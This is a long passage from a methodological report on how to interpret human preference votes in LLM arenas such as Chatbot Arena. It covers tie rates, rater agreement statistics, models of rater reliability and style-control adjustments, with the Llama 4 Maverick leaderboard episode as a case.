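They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts graded 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts. Highly subjective prompts produced somewhat fewer ties, and the other grades made no significant difference. The score gap had little effect on ties, with a risk ratio close to 1 except in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where it fell only to between 0.89 and 0.96.

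This last result is weaker evidence against the usual reading of ties than it looks. With ν = 1, Davidson's formula predicts a risk ratio for ties of about 0.90 when models are 200 points apart, compared with equally rated models. So we should expect roughly this weak a link to the score gap even if raters do vote "tie" more often when models are close.

Lee, by contrast, found that ties are more common in close contests. The median tie rate was 11.4% among the well-sampled Arena pairs from 2023, but 21.1% among those with a margin of 0.10 or less. The correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575.

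Both findings can be true, largely because Lee's pairs covered a wide range. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of decisive votes, a gap of roughly 260 points, which should lower the tie rate. But if we set ν to match the 21.1%, Davidson's formula predicts a tie rate of about 17% for the median pair, which explains less than half of the drop. The two analyses probably also counted different things. Lee's rates are so low that they seem to include only plain ties, while Arena's plain ties and "both are bad" votes together make up about 30 to 40%. Also, only six of Lee's pairs were that close.

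Similar answers may explain some of the rest. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Two versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes and two sizes of the same generation in 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated models. The difference held at most levels of score closeness, and pairs with more similar wording tied more often. Related models also tend to have close scores, so an analysis based only on score margins will attribute some ties to close scores when the cause is similar answers.

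When raters did pick a winner between two versions of a model, they favored the higher-scoring one more strongly than the models' scores implied. The log-odds were 1.37 times the implied value, or 1.21 times when the analysis kept ties in. Between two sizes of Llama 3, the larger won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, though their results against other models implied 60.3%. Raters therefore tied these pairs often but told them apart better than expected in the remaining votes. The same could be true of the six Claude models with nearly equal scores, so frequent ties among them would not show that raters had reached their limit.

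### Why "both are bad" votes rose

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted the two kinds of tie separately in the same public log. Plain ties made up 18.7% of votes and "both are bad" 17.0%.

Chen and colleagues then followed pairs of models whose versions never changed, which left 1.26 million votes. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, while plain ties stayed flat. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. It also rose on easy English prompts, and when they followed the same voters over time, using network addresses to identify them.

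During 2024, raters rejected both answers more often, but when they chose one, they were as good as before at picking the stronger model. The stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change, with a 95% interval of about two points either way for the total change over seven months. The rate of all ties combined rose by about 1.6 points a month, so an analyst who looked only at that rate might well have concluded that raters were becoming less able to tell the models apart. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as they got used to better AI.

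The results for 2023 are less clear. The stronger model's share fell by as much as nine points in the early months and then settled four to six points below its starting level. There were few votes at that time, on a small set of models, so it is hard to say whether raters got worse.

The site-wide figures barely show this. Over the same period, "both are bad" rose only from 19.4% to 20.6% of all votes, because newer and better models kept replacing the ones that raters were judging more harshly.

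#### How the counting of ties moves the scores

Rising standards can also make the models on a leaderboard appear to converge. Arena's 2024 method counted a tie as half a win for each side, as Ameli and colleagues note. This multiplies the preference margin by 1 − T, where T is the share of ties. Two models that are 24 points apart on decisive votes are then 16 points apart when a third of votes are ties, and 12 points apart when half are. The gap can narrow this way even if neither the models nor the raters' ability to tell them apart has changed. This could account for some of the narrowing in an arena's history, so an analyst should recompute the gaps from decisive votes before interpreting them.

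In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of Arena's votes prepared for analysis, a plain tie counts as 0.5 but "both are bad" counts as 0, the same as a loss. Given the 2023–2024 share of "both are bad" votes, a model exactly as good as its opponent would average about 0.415 instead of 0.5.

### Tie rates in 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues' series of tie rates stops in August 2024, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one for 2025 or 2026 that covers the current frontier models.

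The separate figures that exist are not comparable. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people through the research platform Prolific to compare 28 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. After a conversation of at least three turns, each person compared two models on five questions. Ties made up only 10% of answers about which model won overall, but 65% of answers about trust, ethics and safety. If the models were evenly matched, ν would be 0.22 for the first question and 3.7 for the second, even though the same people judged the same conversations. Petrova and colleagues could not tell whether the models were equally safe or whether ordinary conversations gave people nothing to judge safety by.

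Who votes matters too, though less. The overall tie rate was 9.7% among people under 35 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over.

*SlopBench* (2026) describes a small arena where visitors pick the sloppier of two pieces of AI writing or mark both as sloppy. They marked both in 378 of 1,587 votes (24%), though the arena's vote total doesn't match its count of games per model. A "both are sloppy" vote is also closer to "both are bad" than to a plain tie.

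An analyst could start filling the gap with the 135,634 votes that Arena released from April to July 2025. Simply comparing the overall rate with 2024's would be a mistake, because both the models and the prompts had changed.

### Comparisons that are informative

A tie rate becomes useful when the analyst holds the models and the mix of prompts fixed. For a single pair, Davidson's formula gives a simple estimate,

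ν = (number of ties) / √(A's wins × B's wins),

which removes the effect of the score gap. Suppose that two unchanged models receive 1,000 votes in March, with 350 wins for A, 300 for B and 350 plain ties. In September, on similar prompts, the counts are 300, 255 and 445. The estimate of ν rises from 1.08 to 1.61. The variance of ln ν is about 1/ties + 1/(4 × A's wins) + 1/(4 × B's wins), so the rise is 4.3 standard errors and unlikely to be chance.

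But A's share of decisive votes is 54% in both months. The raters have become more reluctant to choose, but they show no sign of choosing worse. If A's share had also moved towards one half, a rater limit would be a much better explanation. The analyst should run the same calculation on other unchanged pairs, since a change in the site's buttons would affect all of them. Chen and colleagues corrected for shared changes in "both are bad" votes by subtracting the monthly changes seen in other models' pairs, which cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

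It also helps to offer "both are good" as a separate button and to sort the votes by prompt difficulty. If most ties are "both are good" votes on easy prompts, the raters are probably right, and the prompts are too easy to show any difference between the models. Removing those prompts should lower the tie rate and widen the measured gap between the models. A "both are good" vote on a hard prompt is more worrying, because one answer may contain an error that the rater missed.

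The most direct test compares the tie rate on pairs from two different models with the rate on placebo pairs, where both answers come from the same model. Raters will not tie on every placebo pair, since the two answers still differ in wording and sometimes in quality. Even between two versions of a model, Bakshi and colleagues' voters picked a winner 56% of the time. If raters tie on 45% of placebo pairs but only 35% of pairs from different models, they are noticing something that distinguishes the models, though it may only be style. About 500 votes on each kind of pair would detect a difference of that size. If the two rates match, the raters may be unable to tell the models apart, or the models may be equal.

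### Forced choice or a tie button

Whether a tie button helps depends on what the raters who press it would have done without it. If two models split 53.5% to 46.5% when every rater must choose, detecting the difference takes about 2,150 votes. Now suppose a third of the raters would press "tie" if they could.

If those raters had been guessing, the button removes only noise. The better model's share of the remaining votes rises to 55.25%, and the study needs about 1,430 votes, including ties. But if they would have favoured the better model as often as everyone else did, the button discards a third of the information, and the study needs about 3,220 votes.

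Some evidence suggests that raters may choose a tie when they could still detect a difference. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated raters who chose "no preference" whenever a difference fell below a personal threshold. This narrowed the confidence intervals but made the estimated differences too small. The guide does not recommend using a "no preference" button with its own software, which cannot model ties. Modelling them would also require extra votes on identical pairs.

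*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a related result for an AI model used as a judge. The model often gave two answers the same score when it scored them one at a time. On 3,662 such pairs where one answer was better, a direct comparison produced a winner 98% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. People may not behave the same way, and switching from separate scores to direct comparisons is a bigger change than removing a tie button.

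A tie button doesn't stop raters from guessing either. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (Jepsen and Jensen, 2026), 92 volunteers listened to speech recordings that different programs had cleaned up. In one test, they heard three clips, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 70% of the time, against 33% for guessing, which suggests that they heard the difference in about 55% of trials. In a second test, they could answer "no preference" but stated a preference 68% of the time. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but some listeners probably stated a preference between clips they couldn't tell apart.

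Forcing a choice is also hard on raters. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) included a "not sure" button partly because earlier work had found that it reduced stress and fatigue. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) objects that a forced choice makes indifference look like endorsement. This matters most for training data, because a reward model would learn from these arbitrary choices.

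Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters both which answer is better, with no ties allowed, and whether the answers are acceptable. This keeps raters' rising standards from affecting the preference vote. An arena that wants to keep its tie button could instead ask raters who press it which answer they would pick if forced to choose. If their picks split evenly while the decisive votes favour one model, the ties reflect indifference or an inability to see the difference. If their picks favour the same model, these raters could still see part of the difference, and the tie rate overstates how many raters can no longer tell the models apart.

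## Measuring whether raters agree with each other and with themselves

Agreement between raters can show that they are able to tell individual answers apart even when two models split an arena's votes evenly. Suppose each model gives the better answer on half of the prompts, and raters pick the better answer 80% of the time. Each model still gets half of the votes, but two such raters who look at the same pair of answers make the same choice 68% of the time, compared with 50% if both were guessing.

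Since almost every arena prompt gets only one vote, an analyst has to take a sample of pairs and show each one to several raters.

### Drawing the sample

The pairs should come from real user prompts, chosen at random within groups defined by features such as subject, difficulty and score gap. If the analyst records how common each group is on the site, they can weight the results to represent the whole arena. Leaving out tied pairs would make agreement look higher than it is.

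New raters don't know what the original user wanted from a prompt, so it helps to compare how often they agree with each other and how often they agree with that user. If they often agree with each other but not with the user, they may be missing context.

The software should randomise the left–right order separately for each rater. Raters who always picked the left-hand answer would agree every time if they all saw the same order, but only half the time if the order varied between them.

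Distinguishing 55% agreement from the 50% expected from pure guessing takes about 1,050 comparisons between raters, by the same formula as for votes. With two raters per response pair, that means 2,100 votes. Five raters provide ten comparisons per pair, so about 530 votes on 106 pairs would be enough. But 106 pairs are a small sample of what people ask, so a few hundred pairs with five raters each would be safer.

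### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one answer in each pair is better and that every rater picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)², so their agreement is

A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

| Agreement between two raters | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
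| 55% | 66% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 71% | 82% |
| 80% | 89% |

Agreement of 55% sounds close to guessing, yet it is what we would expect from raters who are right two times out of three.

The implied accuracy is an upper limit, because some pairs are easier than others. If the better answer is obvious in half of the pairs and raters guess on the rest, their average accuracy is 75%. They also agree 75% of the time, and from that agreement rate the formula gives an accuracy of 85%.

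When raters share a bias, their agreement no longer indicates their accuracy. For example, raters who pick the longer answer 90% of the time, whatever it contains, agree 82% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. Their real accuracy is 50% if the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, and 34%, which is worse than guessing, if it is better in 30% of them.

Low agreement is more informative about raters' accuracy than high agreement. If raters vote independently and the same answer is better for everyone, 55% agreement means their average accuracy is at most 66%, but no level of agreement guarantees that raters are right.

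### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement also depends on how many options raters have and how often they use each one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ),

where Aₑ is the agreement we would expect if two raters used each option as often as they do now, but at random. In a forced choice with randomised order, each side gets about half the votes, so Aₑ is ½ and κ is simply 2A − 1. Agreement of 71% is then a kappa of 0.42. If raters use "A", "B" and "tie" equally often, Aₑ falls to one third, and the same 71% gives a kappa of about 0.57.

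Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of raters, even if different raters see different pairs, so it suits an arena better. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, define it as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement on the same item) / (disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

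Both statistics can fall sharply when almost every vote is for the same option. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters checked 200 pairs of test items, and one accepted all of them while the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. Nakamura and colleagues found a milder case when three PhD students classified political texts. The students agreed 90% of the time on a topic that rarely came up and 72% of the time on gun control, yet alpha was lower for the rare topic (0.37 versus 0.41). Having raters choose between A and B in random order avoids this problem, but asking them "is this answer acceptable?" doesn't if nearly every answer from a frontier model is acceptable.

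#### A majority is not much agreement

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.34 despite seemingly high agreement among its experts. Three biomedical experts per paper answered multiple-choice questions about 24 papers on a virus that might cause breast cancer. At least two of the three gave the same answer in 310 of 336 cases (92%). The study attributed the low alpha to the small number of experts, since one different answer could change it a lot, and used its own measures instead.

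The 92% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because raters can match by chance. If three raters choose at random among four options, at least two of them match 62.5% of the time. With only two options, three raters always produce a majority, so an arena could accurately report "consensus on 100% of pairs" even if its raters chose at random.

However, the alpha probably makes these experts look less reliable than they were. All three agreed on at least half of the questions, and such a low alpha despite that agreement suggests that their answers clustered on a few popular options. It is best to publish raw pairwise agreement, alpha and the frequency of each option together.

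#### Low correlations when everything is good

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 managers to score ten AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The average correlation between two managers' scores was only 0.158. The mean scores on the four criteria were all between 4.45 and 4.66, which left little room for scores to differ between decisions. The paper attributes a weak result on one criterion to this narrow range. The narrow range probably also helps explain the low correlation, although the paper attributes that to the general difficulty of getting consistent scores from experts.

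Like separation reliability, this correlation depends on how much the items differ in quality. If V is the variance in real quality among the items and E is the variance of each rater's noise, the correlation between two raters is V / (V + E). When the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5. If V then shrinks to a quarter of that size, the correlation drops to 0.2, even though the raters are no noisier than before.

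*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that raters agreed less when the AI systems they compared were close in quality, and substantially more when they compared only a strong, a middling and a weak system. Agreement should also fall as frontier models become more alike. An analyst should therefore compare agreement only between samples with similar quality gaps.

The average of several raters' scores can be useful even when individual raters agree only weakly. If two raters' scores correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For the 16 managers, that is 0.75. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected votes on advertisements in chatbots' answers, repeatedly split its votes into random halves and got a reliability of about 0.97 for the overall preferences.

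### Asking the same rater again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how often people make the same choice again when comparing answers from the recent models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Participants wrote their own questions and compared two answers to each. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to personal details about the participant for only one of them. Three days later, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

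The raters preferred the same answer the second time in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be chance, and the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points. The researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so raters might well be less consistent on randomly chosen pairs.

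The accuracy formula also applies to repeated choices. A person who repeats 68% of their choices picks their usual favourite about 80% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't be much above 80% even if that favourite were always the better answer. The true limit could be lower if they remembered some of their first choices, or higher if some of the changed choices were only switches to "about the same".

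A rater who sees the difference between two answers but doesn't care about it would vote as inconsistently as one who can't see it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) borrows the idea of "non-attitudes" from survey research, meaning opinions that people make up on the spot when asked and that change when they are asked again. The paper expects votes to be stable when one answer is clearly better.

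People can be very consistent on a more concrete question, such as how similar two answers are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored similarity on a five-point scale, and no score moved by more than one point when the same pairs came back later in reverse order. On a preference scale, however, a one-point change can be the difference between a win and a tie.

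#### Swapping the order

Repeating a pair with the answers swapped also tests whether raters favour a position. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) derives the expected reversal rates for AI models used as judges. If a judge chooses by content and picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, it reverses its choice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. If it ignores content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, it reverses its choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than half. A reversal rate well above 50% therefore suggests position bias. One AI judge, Gemma, behaved as if it picked the first answer about 88% of the time, which would reverse about 79% of its choices.

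A rate below 50% could come from noise or from a mild position bias. The analyst can separate the two by repeating some pairs in the same order and others in reverse. If raters contradict themselves more often on the reversed pairs, the difference is the effect of position.

Positional bias seems to be small among human raters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions and gives raters' positional bias as one possible cause. But the expected shares of the first and seventh models on the text leaderboard differ by only seven points, so randomising the order is essential.

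### Combining the two kinds of agreement

Agreement between raters and each rater's agreement with themselves are most useful when measured together. In these invented cases, two models each get half of the overall vote, and raters can't choose a tie.

| Raters' behaviour | Vote for A | Agreement between raters | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half want A's brief answers and half want B's long ones; each picks their favourite 90% of the time | 50% | 50% | 82% |
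| Everyone picks the better answer 80% of the time | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| Everyone picks the longer answer 90% of the time | 50% | 82% | 82% |

In the last two rows, each model gives the better or the longer answer on half of the prompts.

The second row is the earlier example of a crowd divided by taste, which only the repeated pairs can distinguish from guessing. If both kinds of agreement are near 50%, the raters are probably guessing or indifferent. If both are high, the raters share a view, and an analyst needs control pairs to check whether it is right.

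### Estimating each rater's reliability

Some statistical models estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known one in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from conflicting records, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a "workhorse" of crowdsourcing. The model represents each rater's errors with a confusion matrix, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) defines as the probability of each response given each true label. The fitting starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's matrix. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

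Three raters show how this can work without an answer key. Write d for 2p − 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If raters make independent errors, the agreement between raters 1 and 2 satisfies 2A₁₂ − 1 = d₁d₂, and the same holds for the other pairs. Suppose rater 1 agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. Then

d₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1) = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64,

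so d₁ is 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 60% of the time.

The method becomes fragile near the rater limit. If sampling error had changed the 52% to 51%, the formula would give rater 1 an impossible accuracy of 107%. The method also can't distinguish a d₁ of 0.8 from one of −0.8, because the agreement rates would be the same if all three raters were mostly wrong. Users therefore have to assume that most raters do better than chance.

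Shared errors are worse because they violate the assumption that raters err independently. Three raters who each pick the longer answer 90% of the time would look 90% accurate, and a fourth who checked the facts would look unreliable. Adding more raters with the same bias would only increase the statistical model's confidence.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, apply a similar idea to arenas by giving each rater k an ability θₖ in the Bradley–Terry formula:

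P(rater k picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₖ(a − b))).

A rater with a high θ nearly always picks the higher-scoring model, one with θ near zero picks at random, and one with a negative θ tends to pick the lower-scoring model. Liu and colleagues tested this method on Arena votes from 2023. They kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 of about 13,000 internet addresses. Predictions improved slightly, from 0.749 to 0.758 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method was much better at spotting bad raters in a simulation, where it scored about 90% at identifying deliberately corrupted votes.

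Estimating each voter's ability, θ, can help an arena remove careless or hostile voters, but it can't show that the whole crowd has reached its limit. Doubling every model's score and halving every θ leaves the predictions unchanged, so Liu and colleagues fix the sum of the abilities at 1. As with Thurstone's Δ and σ, a crowd that became noisier would look the same as models that became more alike.

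### Inability, ambiguity and taste

Raters may disagree because they can't judge the answers, because the question is unclear or because they want different things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually many votes on each pair of answers. They took 50 prompts from Infinity-Chat, their dataset of open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time", and had 25 people vote on each of ten pairs of answers per prompt, for a total of 12,500 votes. People often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

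With 25 votes per pair, an analyst can check whether the votes split as they would if raters were guessing. Leaving ties aside, guessing would produce a split of 18 to 7 or wider on about 4% of pairs, or 22 of the 500. Many more lopsided pairs than that would show that raters see some difference between the answers, even if the models are level overall. Pairs that split evenly are harder to interpret, because the cause could be guessing or divided tastes. An analyst would need the same people to vote again to tell which. Jiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to individual preferences between answers of similar quality. They also found that different models tend to give similar answers to open-ended prompts (many of the metaphors compared time to a river), so raters may sometimes have little to choose between.

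Nakamura and colleagues tested for ambiguity more directly. They gave texts from 14 political science studies to 13 language models, three PhD students and 165 crowd raters. The crowd raters disagreed more among themselves on the texts that divided the students or the language models. Carelessness alone would have spread their disagreements more evenly across the texts.

Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study with low agreement, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students were the paper's authors and had already seen the texts, which may have helped. But agreement between the students and most of the recent language models also rose, so much of the original disagreement probably came from the instructions. Unclear instructions didn't explain all of it, since crowd raters agreed with the students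 less than the recent language models did.

An arena could run the same experiment, although choosing between two answers is a different task from sorting texts into categories. It could ask half of the raters in a sample "which answer is better?" and the other half "which answer has fewer factual errors?" If raters in the second group agree with each other much more, the first group's disagreement came largely from the vagueness of "better". If raters in neither group agree with each other, it is more likely that they can't tell the answers apart.

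Two other methods can help separate error from taste. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides disagreement into parts due to the difficulty of the item, each rater's lasting tendencies, and how particular raters tend to agree or clash. In its case study, much of the disagreement followed stable patterns, which is more consistent with taste or interpretation than with guessing. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had people explain their labels and then check their own and each other's. They withdrew some labels as mistakes, but items still had more than one accepted label on average. Arena raters could similarly read someone's reasons for the opposite vote and say whether they would change their own.

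### Has agreement fallen?

Nobody has shown that agreement in human feedback is declining. OpenAI reported that its raters for InstructGPT in 2022 agreed with each other about 73% of the time. For MT-Bench in 2023, agreement was about 81% when ties were left out, but counting them lowered it to 63%. *TaP* (2025) reported agreement close to 80% on 300 prompts, with ties allowed. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reported that experts comparing research reports agreed 71% of the time.

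These numbers don't form a trend, because the studies differ in their raters, prompts, tie rules and quality gaps. Any one of these can change agreement by more than it varies between the studies.

MT-Bench has several human votes from 2023 on the same pairs of answers, so an analyst could run a fair test by showing those pairs to similar raters today, mixed with pairs from current models. If raters agree as often as before on the old pairs but less often on the new ones, the new answers are harder to tell apart or closer in quality. If they also agree less on the old pairs than raters did in 2023, the raters have changed, or they now disagree more about what makes an answer good.

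## Finding out what the votes respond to

Raters who can no longer judge the substance of an answer can still tell how long it is, how it is laid out and how friendly it sounds. If they base their votes on those things, an arena will keep producing clear winners, few ties and decent agreement between raters.

In an invented example, model A is more accurate and model B writes longer answers. A's accuracy adds 0.6 to the log-odds of a vote for A and B's length subtracts 0.4, so A wins 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55% of decisive votes. If the answers become too technical for the raters to check, accuracy no longer adds the 0.6, and B wins 60%. The preference margin has doubled, so an analyst needs about 260 votes to detect a difference instead of 1,050, but the votes now favor the less accurate model.

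### How style control works

The standard way to measure the pull of surface features is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced when that research group was running Arena. For every vote, the analyst counts the tokens (word fragments), headings, list items and bold phrases in both answers. Each count f becomes a relative difference:

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B).

Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) and very little between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The analyst then rescales each z so that one unit is one standard deviation across all votes, and adds the four features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

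P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))).

The fit estimates the models' numbers and the four coefficients γ together. It can separate the two because no model writes the longer answer every time. If a model wins more often on the prompts where its answer is longer, the fit attributes the extra wins to length.

LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length. If two models are otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the time. Multiplying the coefficient by 400/ln 10 converts it to an advantage of 43 Elo points, which is more than the gap between the first and tenth text models.

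The coefficients vary between arenas. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared ten models that AI agents had trained. The two rounds of voting produced 795 and 1,096 usable votes.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | In Elo points | Huang and colleagues, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 5 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
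| Bold | 0.019 | 3 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

With so few votes, the intervals around the last two columns are wide. The features also overlap, since long answers tend to have more lists and bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. It is safer to read the four coefficients as one combined style effect than to compare individual features such as headings and bold text.

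When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in its ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, so the scores that IT之家 reports are probably already adjusted for style.

### Tone and the Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer. An AI model sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Arena attributes the wins of very negative answers over neutral ones to users who ask for insults ("Roast me").

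These win rates don't adjust for anything else, and better models may simply be more cheerful. In the full regression, length still had by far the largest coefficient (0.238), compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone. Emojis had a coefficient of practically zero, so they don't seem to win votes once the regression includes tone and length.

That same month, Meta released its Llama 4 models. It had tested 27 private variants on the site beforehand, according to a critical paper that Willison (2025) summarises in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, advertised a second-place score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, but Meta released a different version. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were long, heavily formatted and full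 of emojis. In a statement Willison quotes, Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports later rankings, in which the experimental version fell from second to fifth with style control. The released version ranked 32nd on the leaderboard on 12 April.

Ordinary vote statistics would not have revealed a problem, because raters clearly preferred the experimental model. Style control was only a weak sign of one, since its four features accounted for a drop of three places and the two versions were thirty places apart. Picking the best of many private variants can also inflate a score, but Arena estimates that this adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the effect fades as new votes come in.

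The raters may have been fooled, they may have noticed the padding and liked it, or the experimental version may have been better at chat. An analyst could partly test these explanations by checking the facts in the published contests and seeing whether raters chose the experimental model less often when it had made an error. If its win rate was the same either way, the errors made no difference to the votes.

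### Why a style effect does not prove bias

A better answer may also be longer and better organised, so style control could remove some of the effect of quality from the scores along with the effect of style. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

Sometimes the effects of length and quality are almost impossible to separate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer the researchers designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. Raters picked it 66.9% of the time, which they could have done by reading carefully or by glancing at the length. The researchers then brought raters back to judge pairs with the lengths reversed, but they say even this doesn't separate length bias from quality.

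Results for one of Huang and colleagues' models suggest that longer answers can be better. In the first round, the model's median answer was 61 tokens long, and it scored 207 points below a reference model from NVIDIA after style control. The agent that trained it then received the votes and trained it further. Its median answer grew to 508 tokens, and the gap shrank to 35 points. Both gaps are already adjusted for length, so the longer answers were probably also more complete, although the adjustment may have been too small for such an extreme case.

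If style were mostly bias, removing it should bring an arena's ranking closer to tests of capability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested this with about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Across 38 models, the raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with an index that combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for length and vocabulary as well lowered it to 0.64. These differences are within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues also found practically no change, with correlations of 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after. Benchmarks don't measure everything people want from a chat, so these results aren't decisive, but they don't support treating a style-controlled ranking as the true one.

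Some surface effects are harder to defend. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought. A slow model may really have thought for longer, but in Scale AI's data extended thinking helped mainly on difficult prompts, which were uncommon.

Asking raters what they value doesn't reliably show what their votes respond to either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023. The participants had rated helpfulness and factuality as their highest priorities, at about 89 out of 100. But features they hadn't been asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely tied to their ratings as text measures of their stated priorities.

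The arena could test whether formatting affects votes by randomly choosing one answer in each pair and stripping its formatting without changing the words. If formatting has no effect, the formatted answer would win half of the decisive votes. In Zilinskas and colleagues' data, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. If formatting causes an effect of similar size, the formatted answer would win about 54% of the time, and roughly 1,400 decisive votes would be enough to detect it. Length is harder to randomise, because shortening an answer usually removes content.

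### Tracking the pull of style over time

The simplest figure to track is how often the longer answer wins. In Huang and colleagues' first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share was 57% when the two answers were similar in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

A fuller version predicts each vote from surface features alone. Liu (2026) did this in a blog post, using eleven features and about 98,000 Arena votes from 2025. Liu scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that they rank a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Predictions from these features scored 0.656 overall. When the two models had similar win rates, they scored 0.585, while predictions from the models' identities scored 0.53. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

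That is too strong. Liu picked the close contests because the two models had similar win rates, so knowing which models were competing was bound to be almost useless. And 0.585 is not far above guessing. The weight on word count also fell by 76% in close contests, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of length came from stronger models writing more. Some of what style doesn't explain is noise, so we can't attribute all of it to quality.

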